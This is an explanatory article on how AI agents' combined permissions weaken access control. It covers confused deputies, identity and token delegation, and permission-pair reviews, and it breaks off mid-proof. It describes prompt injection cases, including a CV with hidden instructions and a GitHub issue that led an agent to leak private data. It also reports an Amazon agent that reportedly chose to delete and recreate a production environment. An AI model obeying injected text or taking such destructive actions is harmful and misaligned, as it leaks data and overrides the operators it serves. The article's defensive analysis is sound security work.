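# How AI agents' combined permissions and workflows weaken access control

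## Access control and what changes when an agent does the work

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which data. A person or program logs in and requests one operation on one resource, and the system allows or refuses it. Shared computers have worked roughly this way since the 1960s, and most of the rules, products and audits companies use today are based on this model.

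An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. A tool is an operation in another system that the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending a message. Companies now connect the same agent to mail, documents, support tickets and payments. Such an agent can produce a result nobody authorized, even when every login is valid and the rules permit each step.

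### How access control works

Much of the vocabulary of access control comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They picture each protected object behind an impenetrable wall with one door and a guard. The guard has to establish who is at the door (authentication) and what they are allowed to do (authorization). The party at the door is a principal, meaning a person, organization or program whose authority a system can recognize, limit and record.

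In an invented company, Dana is a clerk and Omar is her manager. Dana authenticates when she types her password and a code from her phone. When she opens an invoice, the invoice system confirms that she may read invoices. If she tries to pay it, the payment system rejects the attempt, even though her login is valid. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, so reading invoices and issuing payments are separate permissions.

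Access control models differ in how they determine who gets access. An access control list is attached to a resource. If the list for the invoice folder names only Dana and Omar, nobody else can open it. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as job titles, and then assigns people to those roles. The company can define a "clerk" role with Dana's permissions and give it to the next clerk, instead of adding the new clerk's name to each resource's list. Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on attributes of the person, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, give the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins cardiology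 gets access without anyone changing the rule.

Whichever arrangement a company picks, two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles affect how well it controls access. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges they need to do their job. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers the clerk can name, but cannot print the passenger list. The airline wants police requests for that list to go to the right level of management, and this restriction prevents a clerk from printing it without management's involvement.

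Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If Dana loses her right to read invoices at noon, but the invoice system keeps using the result of a check it made at nine, she can still read them at one o'clock. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about relying on stored results. They also noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.

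Programs need access too. The company's program that mails payment reminders every night shouldn't run on Dana's password, so it has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A program that acts for a particular person often carries a token instead, a digital credential that sets out what its holder may do and often for how long. The usual system for issuing tokens on the web is OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* describes an access token that a program uses in place of the owner's credentials. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of operations and resources it covers. An earlier IETF draft gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a sharing site. She logs in to a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing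 service a token, so the service never gets her password. The token's scope in this case is access to her protected photos.

However, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content, so a program with that scope may send anything to anyone.

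An older gap is that access control decides whether information is released but does little to control where it goes next. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing function "putting strings on information". In their example, a taxpayer gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975, few computer systems attempted this, and none did it completely. Offices have mostly relied on people to fill the gap. Dana can read invoices and send mail, and there may be no technical barrier to her mailing an invoice to a competitor, but she knows she shouldn't and would lose her job if she did.

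### What identity is for

In an ordinary office, a login serves three purposes. It marks a security boundary between what Dana's account can reach and everything else. It is also the input to authorization, because the payment system can refuse Dana only if it can identify the request as Dana's. Finally, it shows who is accountable for an action, so an auditor who finds Dana's name beside an edited ticket can ask Dana about it. Saltzer and Schroeder included this last purpose in their definition of a principal, which they called "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

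When a clerk works at a keyboard, these jobs coincide, because the person who makes a request also has the right to make it and can explain it afterwards. If four clerks share one account, the boundary and the authorization still work, but nobody can tell from the log which clerk made a request. A more serious failure appeared in the 1970s and involved an ordinary compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

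In the 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says the story is nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX, where the company also kept its billing records.

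Then a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which permitted the access, and opened it. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

The user was allowed to run the compiler but not to overwrite the billing file. The compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, where the file was kept, and the operating system checked only the compiler's authority, so the file was overwritten without a break-in. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority to serve a request the requester had no right to make.

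Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, the user's and its own, which would have protected the billing file. But other applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

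The underlying fault is usually called ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name a resource and an operation, and the action succeeds if the program's standing permissions cover it. The compiler supplied a file name but had no way to mark one write as being for the user and another as being for the company. Everyday computing still largely works this way. A program that Dana starts on her laptop generally runs with all of her permissions, whether it needs them or not.

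Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Like a cloakroom ticket, it both identifies the object and entitles the bearer to it. With capabilities, the compiler itself holds a ticket only for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies another for the file that should receive it. A user without a ticket for the billing file can't direct the compiler to write there, and the compiler doesn't have to check file names.

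Hardy reports that capability systems were smaller than comparable systems built on access lists and performed very well. He was then senior architect at Key Logic, which made the KeyKOS capability system, so he was describing a kind of system he helped build. His argument about the compiler does not depend on these claims. Mainstream operating systems kept access lists and standing permissions anyway. OAuth tokens are partly like capabilities because they carry limited authority, but a program with a token for a whole mailbox can still request any message in it.

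### How an agent works

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by the cyber security agencies of five countries, describes an agent as a system built around a large language model, with tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A workflow is the series of steps, often across several systems, by which an agent carries out a task.

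The software around the model, usually called the host, sends the model a request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either an answer or a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to use. The model cannot open a file or send a mail by itself, so the host executes the call with a credential that it holds, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Suppose Dana asks the office agent why a supplier is complaining. With no sequence written in advance, the model might call for a search of the tickets, then for an invoice mentioned in one of them, then for a mail to the supplier.

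Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's tool call is a proposal, not an authorization decision. Something outside the model has to make that decision, and they place it at a policy enforcement point, the component that an action must pass through and that can refuse it.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company behind MCP, explains in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. MCP replaced these with one open standard. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

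According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host runs several clients, each connected to exactly one server that offers tools for, say, files or a database. The host enforces security policies, obtains consent and handles the user's authorization decisions. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

This isolation is sensible, since the ticket server doesn't need access to the company's contracts. But it also means that a mail server can receive a valid request to send a message and have no way to detect that the text came from a contract two steps earlier. Since the July 2026 version, each request has also been sent independently, with no protocol session linking it to earlier ones. Only the host has the whole sequence, so any check on the sequence has to start there.

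### What the agent changes

**An agent's steps are not fixed beforehand.** The company's reminder program does the same thing every night, so a reviewer can read its code, list the operations and cut the service account's permissions to match. Nobody can write that list for an agent, because the model picks the steps as it goes. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Their question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against granting broad permissions and seeing what happens, because agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so that a minor error grows into a major one.

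**Material the agent reads can influence what it does.** Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides instructions in a CV, and the model follows them and approves the candidate. The candidate, who only had the right to submit a CV, has in effect used the recruiter's right to judge it.

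SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command, looks similar. Web developers can prevent it with a form of query in which the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such solution, because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next without keeping the two apart. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give priority to instructions, marking outside material as data, or trying to detect attacks. But David C, who calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the risk.

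That diagnosis is more pessimistic than Hardy's. His compiler had two clear purposes and lacked only a way to express them, so capabilities solved the problem. A model given one capability for the mailbox and another for the payment system may still use the payment capability because of a sentence in an incoming email. Capabilities limit what an injected instruction can reach, but they cannot separate good reasons for an action from bad ones.

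David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model. He also passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent would then have no access to payments while it read mail from strangers. Following the rule would probably make an office agent less useful, since a large part of its job is to read outsiders' mail and then act on it.

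**Four parties may now be involved in one action.** Dana makes a request, the model plans the steps, the host holds the credential, and the payment system executes the payment. Surapani and colleagues observe that all four can be distinct, and that this separation brings back the confused deputy. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case much like Tymshare's. An organization gives an update agent broad write access across its devices so that it can install patches. When an insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

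When an insider acts through an agent, the system authorizes the action based on the agent's permissions, not the insider's. Any log shows the agent's name, and an auditor cannot question the agent about its reasoning as they could question Dana. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent, and the audit records look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. Both scenarios are illustrations, not reported incidents. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and judged that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and let the human contest it afterwards.

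### The office agent

The Australian guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Dana and Omar's company has exceeded these limits. Its office agent handles supplier questions from the first email to the final payment, and has eight permissions to do so.

| Permission | Dana, clerk | Omar, manager | Office agent |
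|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read contracts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit contracts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Issue payments | No | Yes | Yes |

Dana cannot open a contract, change one or pay anybody, but she can send a request to an agent that can do all three. Comparing permissions would show no difference in risk between the agent and Omar, who holds the same eight. But when Omar changes a contract and then pays the supplier, he has reasons he could give an auditor, while the agent can do both within a minute because of a sentence in a ticket.

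## Choosing whose identity the agent acts under

Before the office agent can open an invoice, someone has to choose the account it will use. Teams often choose without much thought, because any working credential will do for a trial. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft, which sells identity products, says teams "consistently fail to answer cleanly" whether the agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority, or some mix of the two.

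The identity an agent acts under determines whose permissions the receiving system checks. The four main arrangements give different results when Dana, who cannot issue payments, asks the office agent to pay a supplier.

| Arrangement | Permissions the payment system checks | Result of Dana's request |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Dana's login | Dana's | Payment fails |
| The agent uses a shared service account | The account's | Payment succeeds |
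| The agent has its own identity | The agent's | Payment succeeds |
| The agent carries a token naming Dana and itself | Both, if the company has set up that comparison | Payment fails |

### The person's own login

Dana can give the agent her password, or start it on her laptop, where it runs in her session like any other program. Either way, the payment system checks Dana's permissions because it can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers. *RFC 8693*, the IETF standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. Within the context that the credential covers, the agent has all of Dana's rights and is indistinguishable from her.

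This takes almost no setup. The agent never has more authority than Dana, so she can't use it to open a contract she can't open herself. It can't confuse its own authority with the user's, as Tymshare's compiler did, because it has only Dana's.

But the agent also gets everything else Dana's login opens, perhaps including her payslips and holiday requests, which have nothing to do with suppliers. Jones and colleagues note that the issuer of an impersonation token can limit its scope or lifetime. A password has no such limits, so the company can't reduce the agent's access without also reducing Dana's.

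NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues against sharing credentials with agents, which it calls a common pattern. Their main objection concerns accountability. Some sectors, such as finance and health care, depend on non-repudiation, meaning that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded under their name. If the agent issues a payment with Omar's password, Omar can say that the agent did it, and nothing in the payment system can prove him right or wrong. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent may ask for a password partway through a task, using MCP's feature for requesting more input from the user. MCP's rules caution against using this feature for sensitive information.

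Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about agents that run locally under a user's account. Such an agent can impersonate the user, has broad access to whatever the user can reach, and may act without the user's full understanding or consent. The company also has trouble keeping a central register of agents scattered across laptops, and people tend to leave long-lived credentials in local files. Fisher and Galluzzo expect local agents to persist because many developers prefer to work that way. They recommend running them inside hardened host software or in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where an agent can execute code but reach little else. A sandbox limits the damage on the laptop, but other systems will still treat a request sent with Dana's credential as coming from Dana.

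Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* covers the most prominent incident of this kind, which occurred in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times had reported, citing anonymous sources inside the company, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused the outage. According to TechTarget's summary, one source said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

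Amazon disputed the report in a public statement, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, although The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

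Amazon's explanation is more compatible with the newspaper's than its statement suggests. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person or any other tool with that role could have done the same, but that also gives anyone who grants agents access a reason to worry about people's roles. Companies often give experienced staff more access than they use because they trust their judgment, which an agent working under the same role doesn't have.

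### A shared service account

The company can instead create one service account with all eight permissions and let the agent use it for whoever sends a request. Other programs may use the same account. The receiving system checks the account's permissions and has no information about Dana.

A service account works at night when nobody is logged in, and it keeps working after an employee leaves. But it suits the nightly reminder program, whose steps are fixed, better than it suits an agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that if the account depends on a fixed key, the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from anything else that has obtained the key.

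The more basic problem is that everyone who can send the agent a request can now use the account's permissions. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state this exactly. They represent permissions as a graph in which users, agents, tools and databases are points, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access the second. Call the set of all arrows R. A confused deputy occurs when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent's action accesses a target, and

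(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The action goes through even though the user lacks access to the target, because the agent has it. In their example, a user logs in and asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The graph has no arrow from the user to the human resources database, but it has one from the agent, which needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the user gets the salaries. The user's login and the agent's permission are both genuine, but nothing checks whether the user has access to the database.

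For Dana, the office agent meets the same condition for reading contracts, editing contracts and issuing payments. The graph's arrows lead to resources and do not distinguish operations, so the company should treat "read contracts" and "edit contracts" as separate targets. Otherwise a clerk who may only read contracts would pass a check for editing them.

Ordinary software can detect a confused deputy using only the permission lists and the name of the person who started the task. A shared service account leaves out that name, so the software can't run the check. Ordinary software can test for little else in Siu and colleagues' framework. They also want to establish whether an action serves the user's goal and which text the model followed, but they treat the functions that would answer such questions as ideals that real defenses can only approximate.

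This kind of sharing can also happen without anyone choosing it. An MCP server often holds the credentials for the system behind it, and that system identifies only the server, not whoever sent the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. Some servers check nothing, others obtain authorization once and reuse it for every later caller, and a smaller number tie authorization to a particular caller and ask again for each new one.

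Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 servers with a program that traces whether a tool call can reach a sensitive operation without authorization for that caller, and ran some of the servers to see which calls went through. Authorization was missing, cached or reused across calls in 2,846 of the 6,137 servers (46.4%). The share was 52% among servers for software developers. They separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

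These figures count servers, but the danger to a company depends on who can reach them. If only one agent working for one person can call a server, that caller can't be confused with anyone else. However, Huang and colleagues observe that several agents, scripts or applications often use the same server, sometimes on one machine. A company that has avoided shared accounts may therefore still have one inside a tool it downloaded.

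### An identity of the agent's own

In the third arrangement, the office agent has an account that no person or other program uses, and the receiving system checks the agent's permissions. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a written purpose instead of a reused service account. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, South (2025) expects companies to adopt something like this first. He calls it an "enhanced service account", an ordinary program identity with added details such as the agent's model, provider and version.

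The company can now narrow the agent's permissions without touching Dana's, or suspend one agent while the others keep running. The arrangement also suits work that nobody has requested, and Microsoft's documentation gives the examples of monitoring network logs and processing scheduled maintenance. If the office agent looks for overdue invoices every night, it has no requester whose permissions it could use, so it makes sense to give it a small set of its own.

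When people do send the agent requests, giving it a separate identity doesn't by itself stop it from doing things for them that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose the company replaces the shared account with one called "office agent" and gives it the same eight permissions. Siu and colleagues' condition still holds in the same three places, because the agent can issue payments and Dana can't. The log will now show the right agent, but the payment will still go out. Fisher and Galluzzo therefore also recommend binding an agent's identifier, credentials and permissions to the user or system operating it.

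The agent's permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access because the first use only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. When an agent acts on its own permissions, each addition extends to everyone who can send it a request, rather than to one person as it would with a human employee.

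### A token that names both

The fourth arrangement includes both the agent's identity and the person's. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, to distinguish it from impersonation. The agent remains a separate principal, and the receiving system can establish that the agent is acting for Dana.

In their standard, a program sends the authorization server one token for the person and another for the party that will act. The server can then issue a combined token with Dana as its subject and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. When the payment system receives this token, it can apply rules to both Dana and the agent. South argues that agents should use this kind of delegation instead of impersonation.

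With both names available, the company can limit each request to the permissions that the user and the agent share. If D is the set of Dana's permissions and A is the agent's, the agent may use only D ∩ A when it works for her. Dana has five of the agent's eight permissions, so the agent can use only those five. Where the system enforces this, the agent can't become a confused deputy in Siu and colleagues' sense, because their condition requires a target that Dana can't access, and the overlap contains none. The agent's own limits still apply. If the company removes the agent's permission to send mail, Dana can write to suppliers herself but can't have the agent do it.

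A token with both names doesn't produce the overlap by itself. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server's policy determine whether to issue a combined token, and they do not require the server to limit the token's scope to what the person may do. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test in which this mattered a great deal. Okta sells identity products, including one for AI agents, and co-authored the method that did better in the test.

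Okta set up a finance server with three scopes: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay and changing anyone's pay. It then registered the same assistant agent both as an ordinary service application, which exchanged tokens on behalf of the user, and as an agent with its own identity. The second version used Cross-App Access, which passes a signed statement naming both the user and the agent. Three employees each made three requests, asking for more each time.

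| Employee | Entitled to | Most the agent got as a service application | Most the agent got with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, engineer | Read own pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read own pay |
| Alice, compensation planner | Read everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read everyone's pay |
| Bob, finance chief | Read and change everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay | Read and change everyone's pay |

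When the agent acted as a service application, it received a token that let Charlie, a standard employee, read every salary in the company, including the chief executive's, and change anyone's pay. With the other method, the authorization server checked the requested scope against Charlie's entitlement and refused the request.

The tokens Okta published suggest that the refusals came from checking the user's entitlement, although Okta says it changed only the identity model. The excessive token issued to the service application also lists Charlie as its subject, but this made no difference because the server had checked only what the application could have. The second method both gave the agent its own identity and checked the user's entitlement. Jones and colleagues' standard does not prevent an authorization server from making the same entitlement check for a service application.

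The test is therefore good evidence that a quick, standards-based setup can give people access they were never meant to have, but much weaker evidence that a company needs Okta's method to prevent this. Anyone evaluating a product advertised as using delegated tokens should find out which component compares the agent's permissions with the person's, and try a request that exceeds the person's permissions.

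It also helps to check whether the token reaches the system that carries out the request. South notes that MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between the client and the server. How the server then logs in to the system behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub, is not fully standardized and often depends on custom code. A payment server might receive a token naming Dana and the agent, then contact the payment system with its own key. The payment system would check only the server's permissions. Unless the server had applied Dana's limits, the payment would go through even if it exceeded them, and the server would be the confused deputy.

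### When a task needs more than the requester has

The overlap also blocks requests that the company would want to allow. Suppose a supplier complains that an invoice was paid at the wrong price, and Dana asks the agent to find out why. The agreed price is in the contract, which Dana can't open, so the agent can't open it for her. Without an agent, she would have asked Omar, who would have looked up the price and told her. The company had no objection to her learning the price, since it only wanted to keep the contract's other terms from her.

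Tymshare's compiler had a similar need. If the operating system had allowed only actions that both the user and the compiler had permission to take, it would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from saving its usage statistics.

Giving Dana permission to read contracts would work, but she would keep it after the complaint was settled and could use it with or without the agent.

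A better option is to involve someone who already has the permission. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets a program request approval from a person on a separate device. Omar would get a message on his phone that the agent wants to read one contract for Dana, and the agent could continue with other work while it waited. If he agreed, the authorization server could issue a token for that contract alone. Microsoft recommends a similar pattern, in which the agent keeps a minimal role and gets more access for a limited time when a workflow requires it. Someone other than Dana has to justify the increase, because if her request is enough to trigger it, the confused deputy problem remains. Omar's attention is also limited, so asking him is a poor solution for requests that come forty times a day.

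For frequent requests, the company can build a narrower tool that takes an invoice number and returns the agreed price rather than the whole contract. The tool would use its own permission to open the contract, and the company would give Dana permission to use the tool. In Siu and colleagues' graph, this adds an arrow from Dana to the price and none to the contract. Building the tool takes more work than approving a request, and someone has to decide in advance which facts a clerk may have, but a person can review that decision. If the company instead gave the agent the whole contract and instructed it to mention only the price, the model's output would determine what Dana learns.

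Groups are harder to accommodate. South points out that teams use agents in shared chat channels where people have different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports this. Suppose Omar asks about a contract in a channel that Dana also reads. The agent can open the contract because both it and Omar have permission, and Dana can then read the answer even if she doesn't have permission to see the contract. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. Applied strictly, this limits the agent to what everyone in the channel may see, so adding one new clerk could make it useless to the managers. Moving such questions to a private conversation may be the only practical solution for now.

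The office agent could sensibly use tokens that name both itself and the user when Dana or Omar makes a request, and a separate identity with few permissions for the nightly invoice check. The company would have to keep the two modes apart, because if the agent could switch to its own identity after the system refused a request made for Dana, limiting it to the overlap of their permissions would protect nothing.

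Even then, the overlap barely restricts requests from Omar, who holds all eight permissions. If the agent reads a supplier's email for him and follows an injected instruction to issue a payment, Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy isn't met, because Omar has access to everything the agent would use.

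## Working out what the combined permissions allow

When the office agent works for Omar, limiting it to his permissions removes none of its eight permissions, so the company has to consider what they allow together. Ordinary access reviews are a poor way to find out because they examine one system at a time. The manager responsible for contracts lets the agent read them so that it can answer questions about prices. The manager responsible for mail lets it write to suppliers. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they let the agent mail a contract to anybody, which neither manager was asked about.

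Microsoft describes the same gap in its July 2026 guidance. Its example is an agent that works with mail, files, tickets and source code. Each connection seems to carry little risk by itself, but together they let the agent correlate data and "take actions no one explicitly authorized as a whole". Microsoft advises companies to analyse aggregate permissions as well as individual roles, but doesn't explain how.

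### Two repositories and one account

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrates how this happens within a single service. A user connected an agent to GitHub, which hosts code in repositories, through the official MCP server. The user's account owned one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub could post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. The agent could therefore read text from strangers, read the private repositories, and write to the public one, where strangers could see the result. Text in a public issue led the agent to copy private information, including the user's salary, into the public repository.

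This was a test on repositories set up for the purpose. GitHub's permissions worked as designed, since owners may read their private repositories and write to their public ones. Invariant Labs concludes that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server alone.

Its main advice is to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and to enforce a limit of one repository per session. It also recommends continuous monitoring. Invariant Labs offers software for enforcing the limit and for monitoring. The limit would have prevented this leak, but it would also block a legitimate fix that involves two repositories.

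In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials that an agent might paste into them (GitHub, 2025). This kind of scan does little to protect most of a company's confidential information, such as salaries, because it only looks for credentials.

### A review in four steps

A company can look for such combinations before it connects the agent:

1. List every permission the agent has, across all systems, in one place.
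2. Name the outcomes that must not happen.
3. For each outcome, find the permissions an agent would need to cause it.
4. Remove one of those permissions, or separate it from the others.

The list of permissions should record what the agent's credentials allow, regardless of its instructions. It should also describe permissions by their effects, because their names can mislead. In the GitHub case, the agent had no permission called "send", but writing to a public repository had the same effect.

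Starting from outcomes keeps the work manageable. An agent with 40 permissions has 780 pairs of permissions and 9,880 groups of three, and few reviewers would read through them all. A reviewer who starts with "contract terms must not leave the company" only has to find the ways the agent can read contract terms and the ways it can send something out. The reviewer only needs to record the smallest combination that causes each outcome, since any larger set that includes it is also unsafe.

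### The office agent's 28 pairs

Each of the office agent's eight permissions can pair with seven others. This counts every pair twice, so there are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. The company prohibits three outcomes, each of which requires one pair of permissions.

| Outcome the company rules out | Permissions it takes | Agent working for Dana | Agent working for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms leave the company | Read contracts, send mail | Lacks the pair | Has the pair |
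| An outsider's email causes a payment | Read mail, issue payments | Lacks the pair | Has the pair |
| The agent writes the justification for a payment and then makes it | Edit tickets, issue payments | Lacks the pair | Has the pair |

If the company limits the agent to Dana's permissions when it works for her, the agent has five permissions, which form 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. None of these pairs is forbidden, because every forbidden pair includes either reading contracts or issuing payments, and Dana can do neither.

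For Omar, all 28 pairs remain, including the three forbidden ones. Acting with the user's permissions prevents the agent from becoming a confused deputy, but it doesn't make an unsafe combination safe. The company accepts these pairs when Omar works alone, because he can recognize a suspicious email and is accountable for the payments he makes.

Removing one permission can't fix all three pairs. Issuing payments appears in two of them, so the smallest fix is to remove that permission and either reading contracts or sending mail, which leaves the agent with six of its eight permissions. An agent that answers suppliers needs to send mail, so the company would probably remove its access to contracts and give it the narrow tool that returns only an agreed price.

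The count depends on facts about the company that don't appear in any permission list. For example, it assumes that suppliers can't write in tickets. If the ticket system turned incoming emails into tickets, reading tickets would expose the agent to outsiders' text, so the company should also forbid combining "read tickets" with "issue payments". If suppliers could view their tickets online, editing a ticket would be another way to send them information. Combining "edit contracts" with "issue payments" could also be dangerous if changed contracts took effect without a director's signature, but this company requires one.

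Dana's ten pairs also include "read invoices" with "send mail". The company allows this pair because the agent's job includes sending suppliers copies of their invoices, but the agent could also send an invoice to the wrong firm. Finding no forbidden pairs therefore shows only that the agent lacks the combinations the company thought to forbid.

### Separating the permissions

Removing permissions makes the agent less useful, so the company may prefer to divide them among several agents. Accountants have long done this with people and call it separation of duty. One employee approves an invoice and another pays it, so fraud requires two people. Saltzer and Schroeder included a similar principle in their 1975 paper, comparing it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

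In the strict form of separation of duty, nobody has both permissions. In a looser form, one person may have both but can't use them on the same transaction. Omar could edit tickets and issue payments, but someone else would have to pay any claim whose ticket he had edited. The looser form suits a small office better, but the payment system then needs a record of who edited each ticket and must check it before issuing a payment.

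Microsoft applies the idea to agents that both investigate problems and fix them. It recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data. For the office agent, separating reading from writing would break up the first two forbidden pairs but not the third, because editing tickets and issuing payments both count as writing. The company would divide the permissions better by working from its own list of outcomes.

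Suppose it creates two agents and returns "edit contracts" to Omar. A correspondence agent gets Dana's five permissions, and a payments agent can read tickets, invoices and contracts and issue payments. Neither agent has a forbidden pair of permissions. But the correspondence agent could summarize a supplier's misleading email in a ticket, and the payments agent could read the ticket and issue a payment. An outsider's email would then have caused a payment, even though no agent could both read mail and issue payments.

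To prevent this, the company has to restrict what passes between the two agents. For example, the correspondence agent might send only an invoice number. The payments agent would then get the amount and bank details from the invoice system, and would have no access to the tickets. If the two agents can exchange free text, the reviewer should treat them as one agent with both sets of permissions.

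Separation of duty also assumes that the second person judges independently. Two agents that run on the same model may be misled by the same sentence, so dividing a task between an agent and a person protects the company better than dividing it between two agents.

### When permissions can change

Reviewing the office agent is simple because its eight permissions stay the same. In many systems, users can share files, create new ones and pass on rights, so a reviewer also has to consider which permissions could exist later. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general method can determine this for every system.

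A table can represent a system's permissions, with a row for every user or program and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command may first check for certain rights. It then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users, programs or objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

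A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. If the table starts in state Q₀, the system is unsafe for a right r when

Q₀ →* Q, and some command leaks r from Q,

where →* means any number of commands, including none. Leaks are often harmless, since owners share files deliberately. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted users from the table before running the test, to find out whether a right could spread without their help.

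They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They show how to build a permission table that imitates any such machine:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the table, and each program owns the next one along.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, and it marks the machine's position on the tape.
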